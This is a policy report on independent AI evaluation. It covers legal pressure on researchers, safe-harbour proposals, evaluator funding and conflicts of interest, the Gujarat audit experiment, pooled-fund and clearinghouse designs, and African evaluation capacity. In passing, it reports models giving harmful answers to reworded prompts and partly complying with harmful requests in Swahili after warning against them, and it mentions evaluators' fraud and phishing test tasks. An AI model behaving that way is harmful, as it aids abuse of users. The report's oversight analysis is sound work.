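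Facebook said that the extension scraped its site without permission and collected data on people who had not agreed to take part. It also cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Facebook had reason to worry about privacy because an academic's quiz app had earlier harvested millions of users' data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. But a senior FTC official replied that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

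Facebook did not sue, so no court decided whether the researchers had broken the law. Other researchers responded by forming the Coalition for Independent Technology Research (CITR) in 2022. It now has about 500 members in 47 countries.

### X and the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which later tested ChatGPT, published reports about hate speech on X, and X sued it in July 2023. X's claims included breach of contract and violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to EFF, a digital rights group that backed the Center in court. X said the Center had used a scraping tool in breach of X's terms and then run a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, according to Courthouse News' *Judge dumps X data scraping suit against hate speech monitor*.

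Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case before trial in March 2024. He relied partly on a California law against "strategic lawsuits against public participation" (SLAPPs). The law lets courts quickly dismiss claims that punish people for speaking on public issues, and Breyer wrote that the case was "about punishing the defendants for their speech". The law also requires a losing company to pay the other side's legal fees. MediaPost's *Musk Seeks To Revive Battle With Hate Speech Researchers* reported that the Center asked for $320,000.

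X appealed. It argues that it sued over unlawful access and scraping, not the report, and that the Center is an activist group that manipulated the data to hurt X's business (MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*). The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 30 September 2026 and has not yet ruled (the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*). One judge questioned X's claim for damages, and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information (Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*). Even if the Center wins, it will have spent more than three years defending itself. An investigator in a state without a similar anti-SLAPP law might have to defend the case for longer and pay its own lawyers.

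### OpenAI's subpoenas

A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, and people outside a lawsuit can receive one. In August 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, and on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin (Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*). The Midas Project, another critic, received a nearly identical demand that covered its communications with journalists and lawmakers.

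OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit from Musk, who opposed its plan to give more power to its for-profit arm. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that Encode had sided with Musk in the case and that OpenAI wanted to find out about conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* also reports that Kwon responded to the charge that OpenAI was punishing Encode for supporting SB 53, a Californian AI safety bill, by saying the company had not opposed the bill.

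Companies in a lawsuit often seek evidence from outsiders, and Encode had chosen to get involved in this one. OpenAI had less reason to suspect The Midas Project, whose founder, Tyler Johnston, said the group had criticised Musk's own AI company even more harshly than it had criticised OpenAI. A search for hidden funders also does not obviously require a group's messages to journalists.

No court appears to have ruled on the two groups' subpoenas, but both groups said the subpoenas had harmed them. Encode had three full-time staff, and in a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Johnston said insurers had refused to cover The Midas Project because of news coverage about the subpoena, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. A successful demand for documents could also reveal the identities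 of whistleblowers or welfare claimants to whom investigators had promised confidentiality.

### Visa bans and deportation

In 2023 a committee of the US House of Representatives demanded documents from the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university programme that studied disinformation, arguing that its research was a form of censorship. The programme also faced private lawsuits, and it lost its funding and leadership before winding down. *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the District of Columbia, recounts this history and addresses a newer threat to researchers, the loss of their right to enter or live in the United States.

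Under American law, the Secretary of State can exclude or deport foreigners whose presence could seriously harm foreign policy. The Secretary normally cannot do this because of statements that would be legal in the United States, except by personally deciding that a compelling foreign policy interest requires it. In May 2025 Secretary Marco Rubio announced that he would deny visas to foreigners who were complicit in censoring Americans.

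In December 2025, 18 days after the European Commission fined X, partly for obstructing researchers, Rubio barred five Europeans from the country. He said they had led organised efforts to coerce American platforms "to censor, demonetize, and suppress" views they opposed. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Musk in 2024 that X could face penalties under EU law. The other four worked for non-profit groups:

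- Imran Ahmed runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which publishes research and presses advertisers and platforms to act on it.
- Clare Melford leads the Global Disinformation Index, which rated news sites for their risk of spreading disinformation.
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg work for HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse.

That month the State Department also told consular officers to check whether H-1B visa applicants had done fact-checking, content moderation or similar work, and to look for grounds to refuse those who had. Technology companies use H-1B visas to hire skilled foreigners.

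CITR sued in March 2026. On 14 July Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy until the case ends, finding that it probably violates the constitutional right to free speech by targeting people for their views. The government had argued that the courts should not interfere with immigration and foreign affairs. Boasberg accepted that the government may have legitimate grounds to act against foreign officials who use state power to suppress speech in the United States. That might apply to Breton, but the other four had no such power. The Knight Institute, whose lawyers represent CITR, reports in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026) that the two sides are still arguing over a request to clarify the order.

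Boasberg did not rule on any individual case, and Ahmed's has gone less well. He is British but lives in Washington as a permanent resident, so he faces deportation as well as a ban. On 25 December 2025, a New York judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him (JURIST, *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed*, 2025). Another judge, Loretta Preska, dismissed his lawsuit on 8 September 2026. She said that Ahmed "very well may have valid causes of action", but that a recent appeal ruling prevented her from hearing them (Singh and Raymond, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*, 2026). She left the order against detaining him in place for five business days so that he could appeal. The Center for Countering Digital Hate asked her to extend it (*We will not be silenced*, 2026).

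CITR told the court that some of its non-citizen members had narrowed their research or stopped speaking in public, and that it had suspended its in-person events in the United States. This evidence comes from the plaintiff, though Boasberg found it convincing. AI research is at risk too, because groups such as the Center investigate both social media and AI. In 2026 the Center reported that Grok, the chatbot on X, had generated three million sexualised images in 11 days.

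### A safe harbour for researchers

A *safe harbour* is a promise or legal rule that protects investigators who act in good faith. Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to offer two kinds.

Under the *legal safe harbour*, the company agrees not to sue researchers who follow published rules. It treats their tests as authorised under the hacking law, makes no claim under the copyright law and waives any terms of service that forbid the research. The company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith, because it could then withdraw the protection from anyone who embarrassed it.

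The *technical safe harbour* protects researchers' accounts, and Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to provide it. Universities, non-profits or a public body could vet researchers in advance and give them access keys, and would be responsible for any misuse. Alternatively, the company could keep its normal suspension system but offer a transparent appeal, ideally with independent reviewers, and restore the accounts of genuine researchers.

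Southen and the NYU team lost their accounts, so a promise not to sue would have helped them little. It would have helped the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which needed protection from a lawsuit. Promises not to sue or close accounts would not have stopped OpenAI from seeking evidence for its case against Musk, and no company can protect a researcher from deportation.

Companies also cannot exempt researchers from criminal law. A researcher who prompts an image generator to see whether it will produce sexual images of children may commit a crime if it does. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue clear guidelines for such tests and, where appropriate, protect the people who run them.

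### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

OpenAI adopted part of the proposal after reading a draft, extending its existing protection for security researchers to "academic model safety research", though the exact scope remained unclear. At the time, Anthropic and Meta protected only traditional security research, such as finding ways to break into accounts, and reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still urging developers to promise not to retaliate against researchers, which suggests that such promises had not become standard.

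American law has changed little. Researchers asked for an exemption from Section 1201 to study bias and other flaws in generative AI, but the Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024. It found that Section 1201 didn't cause their main obstacles, such as account suspensions and terms of service. Some draft federal laws would give certain evaluators immunity. In Europe, the Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to platform data, but it doesn't protect someone who tests an ordinary chatbot or hiring tool without permission.

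Outside researchers have more legal protection in software security than in AI. Many software companies publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, in which they invite outsiders to report weaknesses and promise not to sue those who follow the rules. The researcher reports a flaw privately and can publish it after the company has had time to fix it, usually 90 days. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy is weaker than a law because a later administration can change it.

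The delay suits some AI flaws, such as a prompt that reliably gets a model to help with a cyberattack. But it would be harder to justify waiting 90 days to publish evidence that a chatbot encourages eating disorders, because parents could act on it immediately. AI flaws can also be harder to fix than ordinary software flaws, which a company can often fix with one update. A model that has stopped giving a harmful answer to one question may still give it when someone rewords the question.

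### Would it protect malicious users?

Someone caught asking a chatbot for help with a fraud could claim to be testing it. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what people do, whatever they call themselves. Researchers would have to test only the systems a company has listed, report flaws promptly and avoid harming users or disrupting services. If they came across other people's private data, they would have to stop, report the problem and delete their copies. Brundage and colleagues would make the investigators show that they had met such conditions, which a fraudster who had used the answers to steal money could not do.

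This works well for lawsuits, because a court can examine the evidence afterwards. It works less well for account suspensions, where a company may have to decide within minutes whether to cut off someone who seems to be planning an attack. A mistake could be serious if the model is good at hacking. Vetting researchers in advance would reduce that risk, but it would favour people at universities and large non-profit groups over an artist like Southen or a freelance journalist. Companies could also choose only friendly partners to do the vetting. Appeals would be open to more people, but a researcher might win one only after the company had replaced the model.

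## Who pays for oversight, and does the money compromise it?

Investigators who are safe from lawsuits still need salaries, computing power and sometimes lawyers. Whoever pays for these can usually stop paying, which gives them some influence even if they never use it. The main funding sources differ in who has that influence and in what an evaluator might do to keep the funding.

| Source of money | Who can withdraw it | Likely pressure |
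|---|---|---|
| Fee from the evaluated company | The company, by hiring someone else next time | To report leniently and charge little |
| Philanthropy | The donor, usually when a grant ends | To study what the donor cares about |
| Public grants and contracts | Ministers, legislators or agency heads | To follow official priorities and go easy on the government's own AI |
| Membership fees | Any member, though large ones matter most | To avoid subjects that would drive members away |
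| Levy on industry | The legislature, or whoever approves the budget | To keep the whole industry's costs down |

### Fees and free access

A company has the most direct influence over its evaluator when it pays the evaluator a fee. Kalkar and colleagues compare AI evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings and bought securities backed by risky mortgages.

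Some evaluators accept fees but limit them. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, caps its revenue from AI developers at 10% of its annual total. Under its policy, *We are committed to transparency*, it also reserves the right to publish anything that is not confidential, and it has turned down contracts that restricted this right. When Transluce appealed for donations on the website Manifund, it was earning about 20% of its funding. It hoped to build those earnings into a sustainable business, while donations paid for public-interest work that might not suit commercial clients.

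METR takes no money from AI companies, but they give it significant free access to their models, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Such gifts can be valuable. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, received OpenAI subscriptions worth $120,000 in March 2026, according to its *Financial Transparency*. A company could end such support as easily as it could stop paying a fee.

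### Donors, governments and members

Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI models and tracks the industry, relies mainly on donations. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million in general support from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Coefficient had already given $3.3 million that year for computing power and a project tracking data centres. General support leaves Epoch AI free to choose its own studies, but few other donors could quickly replace a grant that large.

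METR has a wider range of donors. Its first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced a $38 million grant for work by METR and the research institute RAND, with about $17 million going to METR. Its other supporters include several foundations, the British government's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also earns a small part of its income by advising the EU's AI Office.

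Public money reduces dependence on companies, but governments can cut it, as Belgium's government decided to do with the equality body Unia. Mixing public and company money is one way to limit both risks. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Health Effects Institute, an American organisation that studies air pollution with money from the Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Its research and review committees work independently of the sponsors and of each other.

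Organisations that depend on contributions from many companies face a weaker version of the fee problem. Partnership on AI, which brings companies together with campaigners and academics, began with grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google, IBM and Microsoft. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, its main corporate funding supports general operations, so companies cannot earmark it for a project. Companies can still leave, and although losing one might not matter much, a report that upset several large contributors at once could cost the organisation a lot of money.

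Under a compulsory levy, companies cannot withdraw funding from an overseer whose findings they dislike. American law requires listed companies to fund the PCAOB, which inspects their auditors, and those that refuse to pay face legal action. A company that dislikes an inspection can still lobby Congress or the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB's budget.

### Money for civil society

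Campaign groups and newsrooms depend heavily on foundations, whose priorities can change. The Ford Foundation, which has an $18 billion endowment, announced in October 2026 that it would overhaul its spending to defend democracy and reduce inequality. *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers, will throw more* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the foundation will explain its seven new programmes during 2027. One concerns trustworthy information, so some AI investigations may fit. Until the details are published, a group planning a three-year investigation like the Swedish one cannot know whether Ford would support it.

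Humanity AI, an initiative led by 10 American philanthropies, opened a $10 million call for grant proposals in September 2026. Humanity AI (2026) wants projects led by the people AI affects, including efforts to challenge AI that does not serve their communities. But its *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) limits the money to work in the United States on education, labour and the economy, or the humanities, arts and culture. A French group fighting a benefits algorithm could not apply, and an American tenants' union that wanted to test a housing score might struggle to fit its project into one of these subjects.

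A much larger programme has ties to an AI company. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American non-profits in October, an average of about $307,000 each. The grants are unrestricted, and recipients can use any company's AI or none, but they are meant to help organisations explore what AI can do for them. The programme gives priority to community services and local journalism, and advice workers and local reporters are among the people most likely to notice when an AI system goes wrong. There is no sign that the foundation has asked anyone to keep quiet, but a newsroom hoping for a second grant might hesitate to investigate ChatGPT.

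Critics of AI companies fund journalism too. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes the donor as a Silicon Valley non-profit close to the AI safety movement. A newsroom can protect itself with rules like those of Proof News, an investigative outlet that gives donors no right to review its stories and names everyone who gives $5,000 or more in a year. These rules work well against interference in a story, but they have less effect on which stories a newsroom can afford to pursue, because a donor may pay for coverage of extinction risk and not of welfare software.

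### The Gujarat experiment

The best causal evidence on how auditors' pay affects their reports comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Highly polluting plants had to submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules already included safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

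Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. Of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, they randomly chose 233 for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
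2. A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). This covered the average cost of a proper audit and left a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

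Plants under the old system reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees per audit, but a full audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For one air pollutant, fine particles from boilers, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but only 41% of the rechecks were within it. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously. 73% of them were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks.

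Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported readings as legal 28.8 percentage points more often than the rechecks did. Under the new system, the gap was 5.4 points, or 81% smaller. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 points less likely to report a legal reading under the new one, so the change did not come from finding more honest people.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped extreme readings.

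The share of pollution readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many of them remained above the limit. This fits how the regulator punished offenders. It ordered or threatened closure in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than 10 times the limit, but in under 10% where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits seem to have reduced pollution mainly at plants that had reason to fear punishment.

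Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one mattered. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300, but stressed that these figures rested on strong assumptions. The results might fade over time if auditors began to collude with the people rechecking their work.

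Gujarat later adopted much of the new system. According to 3ie (2019), which supported the study, the regulator approved the changes in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network to which the four researchers belong, describes software that assigns auditors at random. Plants pay a fixed price, so industry still funds the audits, but the payment no longer depends on what the auditor reports.

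### What carries over to AI

The experiment shows that certificates, rotation and the threat of expulsion may achieve little if clients can still choose a lenient auditor. Britain's planned register of AI auditors could have the same problem, because companies would still choose and pay their auditors. The experiment also suggests comparing the price of an AI audit with the cost of the staff time and computing power that its tests require. If the price would not cover that cost, somebody should ask whether the auditor skipped any tests.

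The accuracy bonus would be harder to copy for AI. In Gujarat, two teams could measure the same chemical at the same pipe and compare their answers. But two teams assessing whether a model might deceive its users may disagree because they used different methods, which would leave no clear basis for a bonus. A bonus would be more practical for questions with a numerical answer, such as the impact ratio of a hiring tool.

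Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. The experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, many of which could do the same job. Far fewer organisations can examine the most advanced AI models. METR's staff needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic for one assessment. Where auditors need time to learn about a client, as in financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for more than a year.

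The regulator's power to punish plants was part of the experiment too. A truthful report about an AI model may change little if no legal limit applies to the model. The study also compared ways of paying for audits that a law already required, so it provides no direct evidence about evaluators like METR, which take no fee but need a company's permission for access and donors' money to operate.

### Shared donors and former colleagues

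In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (November 2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argued that such evaluators are less independent than they appear. He examined the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the network that Transluce chairs. He found that all but a few belong to a circle in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put large sums into AI safety.

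His examples include Page Hedley, who heads the evaluator Guidelight and previously worked at OpenAI, at a university research centre with effective altruist funding, and at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Similar careers are easy to find elsewhere. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, whose proposals for auditing frontier developers appear earlier in this report, founded his own institute after leaving OpenAI.

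Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected oil companies. He is concerned about public trust as well as actual bias, so proof that a particular former OpenAI employee had sold her shares would not satisfy him.

Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff write down any potential conflicts and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, or at their direction. Transluce also publishes an independence policy. Kalkar and colleagues cite 2025 guidance whose lead author, Conrad Stosz, is Transluce's head of governance. The guidance would bar people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it.

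These rules cover fees, gifts and shareholdings better than they cover donations from investors. METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic. Tallinn is also the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices, according to the commentary *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The commentary adds that an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI and that SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. It also says SaferAI's three downgrades suggest its ratings are not simply favorable.

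Evaluators' best defence is that few people have the necessary skills. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, points out that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model. METR therefore has to compete with those developers on pay to hire people who might otherwise work for them. An evaluator that refused to hire anyone with experience at an AI company would have fewer conflicts of interest but might miss more problems.

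This is a good reason to hire former employees, but a weaker defence of shared donors, because money can come without technical knowledge. Evaluators might answer that they cannot afford to turn much money away. Panellists at a Washington event on AI assurance, summarised in Fathom's *Congressional Briefing*, called the field dramatically under-resourced. Even so, an outsider can reasonably want evaluators with different donors to check the same companies too.

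Bak-Coleman documents connections but does not show that they changed a finding. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over its warning threshold is some evidence against simple favouritism. The direction of any bias is hard to predict, since a donor may both own part of an AI company and fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. The money probably affects what evaluators study more than what they find. Donors worried about catastrophe have helped build organisations that can test a model for deception, but have done much less to support the testing of hiring tools. Critics have made a similar argument about company money in universities.

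Duflo and colleagues could measure bias because somebody rechecked the auditors' readings. Funders could check AI assessments in a similar way by paying a second evaluator, with different donors and few former AI company staff, to repeat a sample of them with the same access as the first. If the conclusions matched, shared connections would be less worrying.

### Anthropic and Accenture

The consultancy Accenture has a more direct commercial interest. In September 2026 it agreed with Anthropic to set up a full evaluation practice. Kalkar and colleagues treat the arrangement as an example of evaluation that a developer commissions and pays for.

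The two companies were already business partners. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that they were forming a joint business group built around its Claude models, and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Accenture earns money by helping other companies use these models, so its evaluators could damage their colleagues' sales by reporting a serious fault. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. Having both partnerships makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but gives it a stake in both developers' success.

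Small non-profits cannot inspect every developer year-round, while Accenture can assign large teams and already knows how businesses use AI. But training people to install Claude for clients does not teach them to detect whether it is hiding something. Accenture could hire specialists, separate them from its sales staff, and ensure that their pay does not depend on the partnership. Outsiders would need to see those arrangements before relying on them much.

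Financial auditing offers a partial model. After Enron's collapse, Congress barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule to stop AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they assess. Accenture's conflict is slightly different because the firm helps sell Anthropic's products to other people. A rule that covered only services to the evaluated company might not cover this conflict.

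### How a pooled fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues would require companies to pay for evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator. Britain's financial regulator can already do this in some cases by appointing an outside expert to review a bank and making the bank pay.

Take a company that sells an AI tutor to schools, and suppose that its evaluation fee is $400,000. The sums here are invented, but the steps follow the proposal:

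1. A law obliges the company to pay the fee in advance, on a scale that reflects the work involved. The money goes to a fund administrator, which neither companies nor evaluators help to govern.
2. The administrator puts $280,000 towards evaluations and $50,000 into a reserve for repeat tests and incidents. The remaining $70,000 supports better methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and the fund's running costs.
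3. Licensed evaluators with experience of AI and education submit plans for testing the tutor. A committee first rejects any that lack the skills or security, and then compares prices. The company can object to the winner only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification.
4. The winner's contract is worth $240,000. It receives $80,000 when it has collected the data, $80,000 when it delivers its evidence and $80,000 when it submits its assessment. The other $40,000 remains available for checks after the tutor goes into use.
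5. The evaluator reports that the tutor often teaches children incorrect mathematics. It still receives the last payment, provided that qualified staff did the work and followed the agreed plan. It would have earned the same for a favourable report.

The findings go to the company, the body that licenses evaluators and, where necessary, a regulator or court. The administrator does not need to see them. If a credible complaint later casts doubt on the assessment, the reserve can be used to pay someone else to repeat it, and neither the company nor the original evaluator can block this.

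Like the Gujarat system, the plan uses a central pool, outside assignment and rechecks. However, it allows competitive bidding where Gujarat used random assignment, and it has no bonus for accuracy. Evaluators would have less reason to please the company but more reason to please the committee, which could start to favour familiar firms or fashionable methods. Kalkar and colleagues try to prevent this with fixed terms, conflict-of-interest rules and rotation among qualified evaluators. They themselves work for organisations in the evaluation field, so a compulsory fund could bring them business.

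Some proposals would give industry a larger role. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends a fund run by an independent non-profit, with advice from companies and civil society. It cites the precedent of the AI Safety Fund, which the non-profit Meridian Institute managed at first. Companies might join such a fund more readily, but they could press for narrow rules on who may assess them and how.

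A company can also put money for oversight in a trust, as Meta did for the Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions to remove or keep users' posts. Meta initially put in $130 million, which it cannot take back, to cover six years. Separate trustees have to agree before a board member loses their contract. But the board still relies on Meta for further payments, so the trust protects the board's individual decisions better than its future.

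### A federal clearinghouse

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes that a single federal body accredit private AI auditors, collect fees and assign the work. The auditors would carry out the tests under government oversight.

Suppose a developer of a large language model joins the scheme and owes the same $400,000. It pays the clearinghouse, which selects an auditor from its accredited firms and pays for the audit with the fee. The developer does not negotiate a price with the auditor or decide whether to hire it again. Some of the industry's fees would also help new auditors enter the market, which matters because a clearinghouse with only two or three auditors would have little choice.

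The largest difference from the plan by Kalkar and colleagues is that developers could choose whether to take part. An opt-in scheme would probably meet less resistance in Congress, and careful developers might join to show that they had not picked a friendly auditor. But those with the most to hide could stay out. Even in Gujarat, where the law required audits, roughly 30% of the plants studied failed to submit one in a typical year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were among them.

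The clearinghouse would also be part of the federal government, and Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. They see this as a reason for agencies to supervise private auditors instead of doing all the testing themselves. An administration that wanted to protect a favoured developer might still pressure the people who assign that developer's auditor. Random selection among qualified firms would make that harder, as Gujarat's software was meant to do.

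A developer that received a damaging report could not switch to a more lenient auditor, but it could leave the scheme and stop paying. Government departments could discourage this by buying AI only from developers that remain members.

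## Who controls evaluation in countries with few resources?

A fund for evaluators helps only if they can also get computing power and access to the models. In Africa, many evaluators depend on others for both, through free credits from AI companies, short grants or a foreign institute's testing platform. Adan and colleagues studied how this affects the evaluators' independence. Extra money does not always close what they call the *control gap*, in which people take part in an evaluation without authority over it.

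### Power, access, adequacy and independence

Suppose a team in Nairobi wants to find out whether a chatbot will help write scam messages in Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues would ask about four things:

- *Power*: Who decides what counts as a scam and how to score the replies? Who controls the computers, data, funding and access to the chatbot?
- *Access*: How long can the team use these resources, and can the provider withdraw them? Does the team run the chatbot itself or read replies that somebody else collected?
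- *Adequacy*: Does the team have enough computing power and time to repeat the test? Do the messages resemble scams that Kenyans receive, or are they translations from English?
- *Independence*: Can the team choose which chatbot to test, publish a bad result and test the next version without anyone's approval?

Power has two parts, control of design and control of infrastructure, and different organisations often hold them. This produces four arrangements.

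| Arrangement | Control of design | Control of infrastructure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, or shared | Others | Kenya's AI Safety Institute in a joint test of AI agents |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or none in use | AfroBench, a test of language models in 64 African languages |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | Lelapa AI, a South African developer that tested its own language model |
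| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator runs the tests | The EU's AI Office in a joint cybersecurity test |

A team can contribute to an evaluation's design without controlling it. For example, the team may write new tasks while another institute decides which harms matter, how to score the answers and how to analyse the results.

### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues searched academic databases, policy reports and software repositories for African evaluations from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, examined 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Each project had to evaluate something identifiable and concern African languages, institutions, users or settings. Its public documents also had to cover at least two of the four dimensions. Three researchers coded every project separately using the same written rules, then discussed their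 disagreements until they agreed.

African teams controlled the design of eight projects, but two were reviews or critiques that ran no models. Of the other six, three depended on outside infrastructure and a fourth, Lelapa AI's, partly did. All four were only partly independent. In one of the four, Masakhane, a community of African language researchers, translated two English tests into six African languages to create a benchmark called Uhura. It tested OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' online services. OpenAI provided free credits and employed several co-authors. The team published its results independently, but the companies could have cut off its access, and it could not examine the models' internal workings.

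Only two projects had high independence, and their teams controlled both design and infrastructure. Sunbird AI in Uganda studied speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu, using about 20 hours on advanced chips under a Hewlett Foundation grant. For the other project, SAfriSenti, South African university researchers collected more than 115,000 tweets in five languages. They relied on university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers.

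Teams that controlled the design of their evaluations but not the infrastructure were never more than partly independent. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. It also depends on their decision to treat a foundation grant as under the evaluator's control while the funding lasts, but a company's credits as only partly so. Sunbird's grant will also run out. None of the 12 projects documented a permanent evaluation team with its own computers and a mandate lasting several years.

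The two high ratings are also weak evidence about oversight of large AI companies. Sunbird tested speech models it had trained itself, so its freedom to publish does not show that it could have checked a powerful developer's product. Uhura did test such products, but its team had less independence.

Hospitals in countries with few resources can lack control over an evaluation for reasons other than a shortage of hardware. Researchers in Barcelona tested whether a model for analysing fetal ultrasound scans worked in five African countries. Hospitals there supplied scans from 120 patients, and ten co-authors from African institutions received credit for collecting images. The Barcelona team designed the study and did the analysis on a single consumer-grade graphics card, so extra computing power would not have given the African hospitals any more say.

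### Three joint tests by governments

Adan and colleagues studied the international network of government AI institutes to check whether poverty alone explains a country's lack of control over AI evaluation. If it did, institutes in richer countries would control both the design and the running of their tests. Most of the network's ten members are from high-income countries, and Kenya is the only African one. The network had published three joint tests, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The researchers recorded each member's role in each test, which gave 29 records because the United States did not join the third.

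Singapore and the United Kingdom helped lead all three tests and ran models in each. The United States and Japan each led part of one test and ran models in it. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office led none of the tests, but each ran models in at least one. Only Kenya and Canada have no record of running any. Canada is a rich country, so national income cannot fully explain the division.

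Kenya's part in the design grew over time. It has no documented role in the first test, although that test included Swahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second test, which covered ten languages and used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Singapore ran two models whose weights are public, and the institutes checked replies in languages their staff knew. Kenya annotated the Swahili replies and wrote the analysis for that language. In Swahili and several other languages, the models sometimes warned about a harmful request and then gave some of the instructions anyway.

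The third exercise tested AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kenya wrote ten new tasks for the fraud section, which had 79 in total. Kenya's tasks covered subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and it also wrote simulated tools for the agents to use. Singapore ran the tests, supplied the annotation guides and led the analysis. France and South Korea also ran their own variations, but there is still no record of Kenya running a model.

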